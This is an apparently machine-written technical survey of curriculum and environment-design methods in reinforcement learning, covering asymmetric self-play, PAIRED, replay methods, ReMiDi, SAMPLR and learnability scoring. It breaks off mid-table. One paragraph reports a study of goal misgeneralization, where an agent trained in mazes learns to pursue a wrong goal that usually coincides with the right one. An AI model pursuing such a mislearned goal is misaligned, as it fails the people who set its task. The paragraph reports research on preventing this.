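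Chance also weakens the guarantee. If Alice rolls a ten-sided die once, gets a 7 and stops, Bob can also roll a 7, but he needs ten rolls on average, and practice doesn't make him faster. With γ at 0.1, Alice earns about 0.9 on average each time.

When a language model proposes a task by writing only a question, nothing guarantees that the task can be solved. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) applies asymmetric self-play to arithmetic and algebra in this way. Its proposer gives no solution, so the solver trains on pseudo-labels from a majority vote.

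Even where the guarantee holds, Alice can set only goals she has learned to reach. Du and colleagues point out that this produces many simple and redundant goals early in training. In their experiments, self-play with imitation learned poorly for this reason. Goal GAN did well where all goals were about equally hard but struggled where some were much harder than others.

Bob's skills also transfer poorly to environments that differ much from the one in which Alice set her goals. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to move a cube, using nearly the same rewards as Plappert and colleagues. Without further training, Bob succeeded 94% of the time in a larger work area. His success rate fell to 27% when the target was inside a box, 2% when the gripper was stuck closed, and 0% when a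 wall stood in the way. When the researchers built Bob's policy from reusable parts and trained a new controller for each task to combine them, success rose to 98% in both the box and wall tasks and 52% with the closed gripper.

### How Alice settles on a few goals

Alice gets no reward for variety, so nothing pushes her to look beyond one goal that earns 6 every time. The argument that Bob learns every route depends on Alice being able to switch to any neglected task, however different it is from her current ones. In practice, training changes her policy in small steps, so she may never try such a task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw this with the swimming worm, where Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction.

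*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by a team that included three of Goal GAN's creators, shows how Alice gets stuck. Alice walked away from a fixed point and Bob had to return to it. To isolate her behaviour, the researchers replaced Bob with a simple rule under which he could return only from within a certain radius. After ten rounds, Alice was walking to one small area just outside the circle, although she could have earned the same reward in any other direction. The researchers then enlarged the circle. Bob now got back from her usual spot faster than she had walked there, so her reward fell to zero. Her rewards didn't guide her towards the new edge, and she stayed where she was.

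Sukhbaatar and colleagues objected that an analysis of this kind relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they considered unlikely in practice. But the problem also appeared when Bob learned normally. In a maze, he failed to learn the way to the goal from more than 40% of the starting points, partly because Alice drew her movements from a single bell curve, which can favour only one direction at a time. In the robot arm experiments, Alice chose each part of a movement from 11 fixed settings, which lets a policy favour several options at once. This may help explain the wide range of goals she found, including a tower of blocks that she steadied with the arm.

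Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggested training several Alices and pushing them to behave differently from one another. Du and colleagues instead reward their generators directly for spreading out their goals. They found this crucial to good results, but someone must first specify the space of possible goals. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (2019) describes a generator with separate training terms for solvability and variety. Without the solvability terms, most of its tasks were impossible, at least for the current agent. Removing the variety term made its tasks less varied from early in training, and they narrowed further as training went on.

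## PAIRED: an adversary that builds mazes and is paid for regret

Alice could set goals only inside a world that researchers had built. In unsupervised environment design, the proposer also builds the world, by choosing values for settings that researchers leave open, called free parameters. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach and a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design).

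Their main environment is a maze of 13 × 13 squares. The proposer places the solver, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall, one at a time. The solver sees only a small area around itself. It earns nothing if it runs out of time, and if it reaches the goal,

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

With 250 steps allowed, reaching the goal in 50 steps earns 0.82.

### Random mazes and impossible mazes

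The simplest proposer places everything at random, a method known as domain randomization. Scattered blocks rarely line up into corridors or rooms, so the solver gets little practice at finding its way around long walls. A random proposer also can't make its mazes harder as the solver improves.

A minimax adversary does respond to the solver, because its reward is the negative of the solver's return. But it gets the most reward by walling off the goal, so the solver learns nothing.

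Dennis and colleagues saw the same thing with a simulated hopping robot, where the proposer pushed on the robot's joints. They gradually raised the proposer's strength over 300 rounds of training until it equalled the robot's. The minimax proposer could then make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

### Regret, estimated with a second agent

PAIRED rewards the proposer for the solver's regret instead:

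regret = return of the best possible policy − solver's return

This is zero for a walled-off maze, but nobody knows the best possible return in a newly built one. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same mazes and uses its results in place of the best possible return. Dennis and colleagues call the solver the protagonist and the proposer the adversary. One round goes as follows.

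1. The proposer builds a maze.
2. The solver and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The system subtracts the solver's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the proposer to increase this estimate, and adjusts the two agents to do better in the maze.

Suppose the proposer can choose between three mazes:

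| Maze | Antagonist's return | Solver's return | Reward of a minimax adversary | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

A minimax adversary does best with the walled-off maze, but a proposer rewarded for regret gets a positive reward only for the medium one. Positive regret also proves that the maze can be solved, because the antagonist must have reached the goal. Alice proved that each goal was reachable by reaching it herself, whereas PAIRED uses a separate agent for this.

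The speed bonus steers the proposer towards the easiest mazes that the solver fails. The antagonist gets a reward of 0.91 for finishing a short maze in 25 steps and 0.55 for finishing a long one in 125, so if the solver fails both, the short maze has the higher regret. Once the solver learns the short maze, the regret for that maze falls and the proposer must move on to a harder one.

### What the guarantee promises

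The guarantee assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three parties could do better by changing its own policy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the proposer and the antagonist also could not do better by changing together, the solver has a minimax regret policy, one that makes its largest regret over all mazes as small as possible. Without the assumption about joint changes, they prove only that the solver does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

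An example in the PAIRED paper's appendix shows why minimax regret is attractive. One policy scores 75 in each of five environments. Each alternative policy scores 100 in four of them and 0 in the remaining one. Training on random environments favours the alternatives, which average 80. Minimax regret favours the first policy because its largest regret is only 25, compared with 100 for each alternative.

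They also prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Some policy must be able to do this, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores among successes or among failures. The maze reward breaks the second condition because successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, while the slowest success beats a failure by only 0.1. A minimax regret policy could therefore still fail in a long maze, where even the best policy scores low.

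The guarantee also does not establish that training ever reaches the equilibrium. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) stress that the same limit applies to their extension of the theory.

### Results in mazes

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes and with minimax adversaries. They measured the shortest path from start to goal in each proposed maze, counting unsolvable mazes as 0. The average kept rising only under PAIRED, and its solvers came to complete mazes with a shortest path of about 15 steps, longer than under the other methods. Because the researchers did not report the share of solvable mazes separately, the rise could reflect fewer impossible mazes, longer solvable ones, or both.

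They then tested the trained solvers on mazes designed by hand. All methods did well on simple layouts, though minimax training lagged when there were more blocks than usual. The two hardest layouts separated them:

| Test layout | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Random mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure rests on only 50 attempts, ten by each of five separately trained solvers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

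PAIRED also depends on the proposer's first mazes. In a version where the proposer went through all 169 squares in order and chose what to put in each, the solvers managed paths of only about 2 steps. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained proposer mostly built impossible mazes. If every maze is impossible, the solvers can't learn, and neither can the proposer, because every maze has zero regret.

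### Building web pages

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, had the proposer build websites. It chose how many pages to make and filled them from a stock of 40 elements, such as menus, text boxes and product displays. Twenty-six of the elements added something to the solver's instructions, such as a departure date to enter in the right box. The other 14 mostly served as distractions.

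The original PAIRED failed to learn in this environment. One reason was that the two agents scored almost the same, especially early on, so the estimated regret was close to zero whatever the proposer built. Gur and colleagues removed the fixed roles and compared the better agent with the average of both:

regret = higher return − average of the two returns

This equals half the gap between the agents, whichever is ahead. Unlike the original estimate, it can't turn negative when the solver overtakes the antagonist. But it is still zero when the agents tie, so Gur and colleagues added a budget term, which rewards the proposer for adding elements when the better agent is doing well and for leaving spaces empty when that agent is doing badly.

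With both changes, solvers completed more than 80% of the easiest tasks on test sites they had not seen in training, including login forms and flight bookings. The share of page elements that the solver had to use rose from about 60% during training, so the pages did not get easier. Early in training, a fixed schedule that steadily added elements beat the flexible version without the budget term, but the schedule's results dropped when the pages became too hard.

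In mazes, however, Dennis and colleagues found that the flexible choice of antagonist did worse than fixed roles. They suggest that the proposer and the antagonist can't work together when the antagonist keeps changing, and the guarantee assumes that they can.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The antagonist is only a stand-in for the best possible policy, and the estimate can miss a useful maze in two ways:

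| Problem | Best possible return | Antagonist | Solver | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The antagonist is too weak | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The two agents are alike | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

When the antagonist is too weak, a hard maze looks the same as an impossible one. Gur and colleagues point out that if the antagonist stops improving, the solver only has to catch up with it. After that, the proposer can't push the solver any further.

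When the antagonist and the solver are alike, even a maze of suitable difficulty gives the proposer no reward. Measuring regret as the antagonist's best result minus the solver's average leaves some reward, but only if results vary between attempts. That variation can mislead the proposer when an outcome is random, because training can't remove the regret.

Even an accurate regret estimate can lead to a bad curriculum. When Jiang and colleagues had PAIRED design tracks for a simulated racing car, the proposer settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that early tracks exploited the solver's weaknesses so heavily that it never recovered. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps of training, but after 5 million the solver still could not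 drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. The proposer kept being rewarded for the regret on these tracks, so its training gave it no incentive to change them, although the solver was learning nothing from them.

The proposer is also hard to train. It receives one reward, only after finishing a maze, with no indication of which blocks mattered. Both agents also keep changing, so the same maze may earn a different reward later. Mediratta and colleagues found that the proposer's choices often narrowed too early to a few designs, and that in one maze experiment its mazes became emptier as training went on.

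Because of these problems, a much simpler method could compete with PAIRED. Prioritized Level Replay generates mazes at random, estimates the solver's regret on each without an antagonist, and uses that estimate as a gate, keeping the highest-scoring mazes for training. Jiang and colleagues found that it significantly outperformed PAIRED on unseen mazes well before 250 million training steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion.

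### Repairing PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes. First, they added an entropy bonus that rewarded the proposer and both agents for varying their choices, to discourage them from settling early on a narrow set. Second, they trained the solver to imitate the antagonist, as Bob imitated Alice in the robot arm experiments, and in one version the antagonist also imitated the solver. Third, they replaced the trained proposer with a program that randomly edits earlier mazes and keeps those with high regret.

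The table shows average returns on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, and average solve rates on 12 unseen mazes after two kinds of training. The last row gives the best replay method in each comparison. In the last column this is ACCEL, which also edits its stored mazes.

| Method | Racing tracks | Mazes, after training with 25 blocks | Mazes, after training with 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
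| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| Solver copies antagonist | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Bonus, and solver copies antagonist | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Bonus, and both copy each other | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best replay method | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus helped in every case, which suggests that narrowing was a large part of the problem. Copying helped less consistently. It helped most on the racing tracks, where the solver was far behind the antagonist and had much to learn from it. In the 25-block mazes, the two agents were about equally good, and copying without the large bonus gave no improvement. The random editing program did worse in mazes than a trained proposer with the bonus.

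A repaired PAIRED could beat replay on the racing tracks and come close to it in mazes. But no single version was best in every environment, and Mediratta and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one.

### Regret-based design in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly estimates regret without an antagonist. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes one common estimate, which compares the best return so far in an environment with the return the solver now expects. Replay methods use this estimate to decide which environments to keep. Some researchers no longer use regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, selects environments by learnability.

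The case for training a proposer is stronger when useful environments are rare. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds a key and a locked door to the maze. In most random mazes the solver can walk around the door and ignore the key. Mazes that require the key become harder to find by random search as the grid grows.

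Their proposer builds the maze while the solver explores it, adding only the squares that come into view, so it can receive a reward for each part of the maze instead of one reward at the end. In ordinary 13 × 13 mazes this did about as well as replay, while a proposer that built the whole maze in advance did far worse than every other method, including random mazes. The new method performed best in mazes with keys and doors, and it led by a wide margin on grids of 17 × 17 and 21 × 21. Training took about four times as long as with replay. The method also scores any maze the solver has never solved as zero, so it still can't distinguish a very hard maze from an impossible one.

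*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives a guarantee about training itself, which PAIRED lacked. Under certain assumptions, its algorithm takes a limited number of steps to reach a policy that small adjustments can barely improve against the hardest mix of environments. This is weaker than minimax regret, because a very different policy might still do better.

Regret is also used in AI safety. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually coincides with the right one. A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so ordinary training may produce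 that policy. A proposer that maximises regret would set the mazes in which the mouse goes wrong. The researchers prove that a policy close to minimax regret cannot pursue the wrong goal in this way to any large degree.

In the experiments, training on random mazes produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of them had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods tested learned the right goal when only 1% did. But the result depended on how accurately they estimated regret. In a harder game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random training when it estimated regret from the best return so far. The mouse seldom scored well by chance in the levels that would have exposed its mistake, so the estimate of regret for those levels was too low. When a program calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL learned the right goal even if such levels were very rare.

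## When regret cannot be reduced: hidden goals and random outcomes

Part of PAIRED's guarantee requires a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Dennis and colleagues could assume this for mazes, but in some environments no such policy exists because the solver can't observe the information it needs. In others, the outcome is random and no information would help. In both cases, a proposer rewarded for regret can keep setting tasks that teach the solver nothing.

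### A goal that the solver cannot see

Suppose a corridor ends in a junction, and the goal lies at the end of the left or the right arm. The proposer picks the side when it builds the maze, and the solver can't see the goal until it has turned. Reaching the goal earns 1. Regret compares the solver with the best policy for that particular maze. If the goal is on the left, that policy simply turns left and earns 1. If the solver turns left with probability q, then

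regret with the goal on the left = 1 − q

regret with the goal on the right = q

The solver can lower its regret in one maze only by raising it in the other. Its worst-case regret is lowest when q is 0.5, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in both mazes. Researchers call this regret irreducible because practice cannot reduce it. If every other maze has a regret below 0.5, the proposer gets the most reward for building junctions, even when the solver could still learn from the other mazes.

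### An outcome that nobody can control

Suppose a lottery replaces the junction and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the solver does. The solver and the best possible policy both average 0.5, so the true regret is zero, and a proposer with access to the true regret would ignore the lottery.

PAIRED's estimate, the antagonist's best return minus the solver's average, is wrong here. In four attempts, the antagonist wins at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 0.94, so on average

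estimated regret = 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44

More attempts make the error worse. The estimate averages 0.25 with two attempts and almost 0.50 with eight, because each extra attempt gives the antagonist another chance to win. Comparing the two agents' average returns would remove this bias, but Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best return made the proposer's reward less noisy.

A coin toss can cause either problem, depending on when the coin is tossed. If the proposer sets the result when it builds the level, the best policy for that level always calls it correctly, and a solver that has to guess has an irreducible regret of 0.5. If the simulator tosses the coin after the solver calls it, even the best policy can only guess, and the true regret is zero.

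### How prioritized level replay estimates regret

Randomness also inflates the estimates that replay methods use. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the original version. A level is one fixed configuration of the environment, such as a single maze. Before each episode, the system either draws a new random level or replays an earlier one, which it picks as follows:

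chance of replaying a level = (1 − ρ) × share based on its score + ρ × share based on the time since its last visit

The second term, weighted by ρ, accounts for scores going out of date as the solver changes. In 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the method raised the average normalised score on unseen levels by 28% compared with choosing training levels uniformly at random.

A network predicts the solver's return from each state. At each step, the system compares this prediction with an estimate based on what happened next. The difference is a surprise, which may be good or bad, and the original score is the average size of these surprises. The network learns that levels that are far too hard always end in failure, and levels the solver has mastered are just as predictable. Large surprises should therefore come from levels at the edge of the solver's ability.

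The researchers warned that replay may narrow to a few levels unless any such score shrinks as the solver revisits a level. A lottery breaks this condition because its results stay surprising no matter how often the solver plays.

In their 2021 work on replay, Jiang and colleagues objected that the size of the surprises does not generally correspond to regret and can favour policies with highly variable results. They used two other estimates instead:

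positive value loss = average over all steps of max(surprise, 0)

maximum Monte Carlo = average over all steps of (best return so far on this level − predicted return)

Positive value loss counts only good surprises, on the idea that they show room for improvement.

The new version, robust prioritized level replay, also stopped training the solver on newly drawn levels and used them only for scoring. Training on unscreened levels can pull the solver towards policies that do well on random levels at the expense of worst-case performance. In the car racing tests, the new version trained on half as much data as the earlier version and still drove better on unseen tracks.

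The table gives the average value of each estimate for tasks with a reward of 1 or 0 after a single decision. These values hold if the network already predicts the average reward correctly, the solver has won at least once, and PAIRED's antagonist also has to guess at the junction.

| Task | True regret | Size of surprise | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo | PAIRED, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
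| Mastered maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction with a hidden goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Lottery that pays half the time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Lottery that pays one time in ten | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

All four estimates give the junction and the even lottery the same score, although only the junction has any regret. The rarer lottery has the most effect on maximum Monte Carlo. After one win, the best return is 1 and the predicted return stays at 0.1, so the score stays at 0.9 however often the solver plays.

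### Why learning stagnates

Measured perfectly, regret would be zero for lotteries but still high for tasks with hidden goals. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this problem with a mixture of junctions and ordinary mazes. At a junction, the correct turn earned 1 and the wrong turn −1, so a solver that guessed averaged 0 and had a regret of 1. In the ordinary mazes, regret never exceeded 0.9.

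Under minimax regret, a policy therefore only has to keep its regret to 1 or less. A policy that guesses at junctions meets this standard whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, and chance determines which of these policies training produces. At equilibrium, the proposer builds each junction half the time and never builds an ordinary maze, so a solver that hasn't yet learned to solve ordinary mazes has no opportunity to learn.

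Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. They accept that a proposer that learns more slowly, or earns a larger bonus for varied choices, would reduce the damage. But such a proposer would still spend much of its time on levels that the solver cannot learn from.

### ReMiDi: setting aside the levels with the most regret

Their solution plays the regret game several times, each time on fewer levels.

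1. The proposer and the solver train until they reach equilibrium. In the example, the proposer settles on junctions and the solver guesses.
2. The solver's behaviour is now fixed for every sequence of observations and actions that it could encounter in those levels.
3. The proposer loses access to those levels and looks for the highest regret among the rest, so the solver now trains on ordinary mazes.
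4. The process repeats until the proposer has used every level.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the solver's worst-case guarantee and its regret on earlier levels, and never raises the highest regret among the remaining levels. They call the resulting policy Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret.

Because the solver's behaviour on earlier levels is fixed, it must act the same way on any remaining level that looks just like one of them, even if another action would be better there. Minimising regret afresh at each point in an episode can be worse, as a betting example shows. The solver must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average, a regret of $2. If it instead minimises worst-case regret after seeing the signal, it treats both levels as possible but ignores how likely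 each one is, so it bets at random and its regret rises to $100.

The practical algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), runs robust prioritized level replay for a fixed period, as a stand-in for reaching equilibrium, and then starts a new store of levels. Before admitting a level to the new store, it repeats the solver's actions in every level of the earlier stores and compares the observations. It rejects the level if its observations match those from an earlier level throughout. If they match only at first, the solver trains only on the part where they differ.

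Experiments compared ReMiDi with ordinary robust replay, using exact regret for both wherever it could be calculated. The first test had six one-step levels. When the solver could tell them apart, robust replay reached zero regret on every one. When the levels formed pairs that looked identical, robust replay ended up sampling only the pair with the highest regret, and the solver never learned the best behaviour for the others. ReMiDi reached the best possible result on all six levels.

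In the maze test, half of the randomly generated levels were junctions. Ordinary replay trained almost entirely on these and did worse than ReMiDi on unseen mazes. In a second version, levels could blindfold the solver instead. Ordinary replay again trained almost entirely on these, but its solver still completed many of the test mazes, fewer than ReMiDi's did.

The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. In some levels the solver could see which lever was correct, and earned 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest it had to guess, and earned 10 if it was right and −10 if it was wrong. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. Ordinary replay favours levels with high regret, so it trained almost entirely on those with hidden answers. When the answer was hidden, ReMiDi and ordinary replay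 both guessed correctly about one time in 64. When it was visible, ReMiDi was always right and ordinary replay failed. The two policies were still equally good by the standard of minimax regret, which counts only the worst case.

The last test used simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its movements. In others, it had to take an arbitrary required action, without being able to observe which one was required, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows average returns for walking without distortion, over ten training runs.

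| Robot | Ordinary replay | Minimax adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues designed the experiments to produce irreducible regret. They note that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level. Crude regret estimates also helped limit the problem, because they do not reliably select the levels with the most regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the two replay estimates track success rate rather than regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

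In theory, ReMiDi may need as many rounds as there are levels, though the experiments used two to four. It also needs to know which observations each earlier level could produce. The test environments were deterministic, so repeating the same actions always gave the same observations. If a level contained a television showing random static, comparing observations would fail because the same level would look new each time. Beukman and colleagues suggest making the random seed part of the level, or training a model to judge which observations are likely. ReMiDi's guarantees, like PAIRED's, hold only at equilibrium.

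### A curriculum that teaches the wrong odds

Hidden information causes another problem even when the solver keeps learning, because a proposer that chooses levels selectively also changes how often chance events occur in training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have invisible ice. The car needs practice on ice, but if most of its training roads are icy, it may learn to drive too slowly in good weather. The share of icy roads in training would not matter if the car could see the ice, because it could then learn a separate response to each kind of road.

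They demonstrated the problem in a game where the solver passes through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and nothing shows which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and pays 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and pays 10:

average return from always eating the apple = 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

average return from always eating the banana = 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

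The banana is therefore the better choice. But if the curriculum raises the apple's share to 80%, the apple averages 2.4 and the banana 2.0. The apple becomes the better choice once its share passes 10/13, or about 77%.

A proposer that maximises regret has a reason to push the share back and forth across this line. While the solver eats bananas, only the apple levels have regret, so the proposer selects more of them. Once the solver switches to apples, the banana levels have the most regret. In the experiment, robust replay made the odds swing widely. It performed worse than training on random levels, where the average return levelled off at about 1.

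A simple fix, called naive grounding, lets the curriculum choose the rooms but draws the correct fruit at its true odds. This worked well because the fruit affected only the final reward. With icy roads, the same fix would prevent the curriculum from giving the car extra practice on ice, since ice would be as rare in training as in reality.

### SAMPLR: rare situations with the true odds

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum choose unusual levels but corrects what the solver learns from them. In the icy driving test, each step of training went as follows.

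1. The car drives on a track that the curriculum has selected, perhaps one with a lot of ice.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion.
3. It redraws the ice on the road ahead, using the true odds given the ice that the car has already met.
4. It carries out the car's action, and the solver trains on the resulting reward and next state instead of those from the selected track.

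The true ice rate varied from day to day and averaged 1 in 16. After each stretch of road, the expected rate for the road ahead was

(1 + icy sections so far) ÷ (16 + all sections so far)

If 4 of the first 10 sections were icy, the expected rate rose from about 6% to 5/26, or 19%. The solver practised in unusually icy conditions but still learned what tends to follow them in reality.

Jiang and colleagues trained cars on generated tracks and tested them on the longer Formula One tracks. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

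| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Robust replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of sections | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under normal conditions and did better on very icy tracks, where it had given the car more practice. Replay without any correction did worst throughout. It showed the car less ice than random training did, so the problem was not that it made the car too cautious. Clear tracks were probably replayed more because their returns were higher, which raised their regret estimates.

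SAMPLR requires a simulator that can return to any chosen state. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) calls a similar ability, resetting an environment to arbitrary configurations, a core assumption of all environment design methods. SAMPLR also needs the true odds, or enough real samples to estimate them. The driving test supplied both the exact odds and a perfect simulator, so it does not show how well the correction would work with learned approximations.

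Finally, the curriculum must keep including every kind of level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising proposer may leave some kinds out, as it does when it builds only junctions. SAMPLR would then correct the odds within the junction levels but would not bring back the ordinary mazes.

### Random outcomes in later estimates

Neither method removes the false regret that a lottery produces. ReMiDi's main tests avoided it by calculating regret exactly. SAMPLR still scores levels by surprises, and a lottery keeps producing them even when its outcomes are drawn at their true odds.

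A newer estimate has the same weakness. Mead and colleagues argue that positive value loss favours levels where the solver does better than expected, while hard levels tend to bring bad surprises. They also point out that maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, looks for promising positions that the solver failed to use. In simplified form,

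estimated regret = highest forecast during the run − final return

where each forecast adds the reward so far to the predicted future return. If the solver reaches a position that it usually wins from and then loses, the estimate is high. The reasoning is that the best policy could have achieved at least the highest forecast, but this holds only if the forecasts are accurate and the environment is deterministic. Before an even lottery, the forecast is 0.5. A loss then counts as a regret of 0.5 and a win as zero, so the lottery averages 0.25 although the solver has made no mistake.

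Replacing regret with learnability does not solve this either, because p(1−p) is highest for an even lottery.

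## Learnability scores in simulated navigation

Regret estimates can be wrong even where nothing is random. Rutherford and colleagues studied them in JaxNav, a simulation they built in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal on an 11-by-11-metre map. Walls cover up to 60% of the map. The robot senses nearby obstacles with a laser scanner and loses points for hitting them.

### What the estimates track

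The researchers took a solver that had trained with prioritized level replay and had it attempt random levels. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it almost never solved to those it almost always solved. They then ran more attempts and compared each level's regret estimates with its solve rate.

| Regret estimate | Correlation with solve rate |
|---|---|
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.61 |
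| Positive value loss | 0.51 |
| Size of surprise | 0.07 |

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, where p is the solve rate. An accurate estimate of regret should therefore fall as the solve rate rises, but the two estimates most common in replay methods rose with it. Both depend on the solver's forecasts of its returns, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect are bad because the solver senses only part of the map.

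These correlations come from one solver in one environment. The levels that each method stored during training, averaged over three runs, point the same way:

| Levels | Average solve rate | Median solve rate | Average p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Replay with maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
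| Random levels, no selection | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |

The highest possible value in the last column is 0.25. The replay methods had filled their stores with levels the solver had already mastered.

### Learnability as a variance

Let X be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. X² always equals X, so both average p, and

variance of X = average of X² − (average of X)² = p − p² = p(1−p)

Learnability is therefore a measure of how inconsistent the solver's results are.

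| Solve rate p | Regret on a solvable level, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The strength of a GRPO update, √(k(G−k))/G, is the square root of this variance with k/G in place of p.

Rutherford and colleagues also interpret the score p(1 − p) as a product of two factors. The first, p, is the probability that the solver succeeds, which is when it learns, and the second, 1 − p, is the most that its solve rate can still rise. They took the score from Tzannetos and colleagues (2023), who showed for two simple kinds of learner that picking the task with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at the next step. For example, if a solver has a single adjustable number θ and its solve rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope of p is p(1 − p). Raising θ by 0.1 then lifts a solve rate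 of 50% by 2.5 percentage points and one of 90% by 0.9 points.

### Sampling for Learnability

The researchers built a training method called Sampling for Learnability around this score. A random generator, rather than a trained proposer, supplies the levels, and the method uses the score to select among them. With the default settings, it works as follows.

1. The generator draws 5,000 random levels.
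2. The solver plays each level for 2,000 time steps, starting again whenever an attempt ends. It does not learn from these attempts. The share that succeed is the estimate of p.
3. The system calculates p(1−p) for every level and stores the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
4. The solver trains for 50 updates. Each update uses 256 levels, half from the store and half newly generated at random.
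5. The system replaces the store by returning to step 1, because the solver's abilities have changed.

The best settings varied between environments. The researchers kept the half-and-half mix in mazes, but in JaxNav they used no random levels in step 4 and stored only 100 levels. The stored levels had an average solve rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22.

### A test on each solver's worst levels

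Researchers usually test solvers on a few hand-designed levels, which are an arbitrary sample. An average over random levels has a different weakness, because most random levels are easy and hide the rare failures. Rutherford and colleagues therefore looked for each solver's worst levels:

1. They drew 10,000 random levels and kept only solvable ones in the sample.
2. The solver attempted each level ten times.
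3. They picked out the levels with the lowest solve rates, such as the worst 1%.
4. The solver attempted those levels again, and only these new attempts counted.

The second round of attempts matters because some levels look bad only through bad luck in the first.

In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar averages over the whole sample, but Sampling for Learnability did better than replay, ACCEL and random levels on the worst levels. The table shows how many of the 10,000 levels had a solve rate of at least 90%, averaged over training runs.

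| Training method | JaxNav, one robot | JaxNav, four robots | Mazes |
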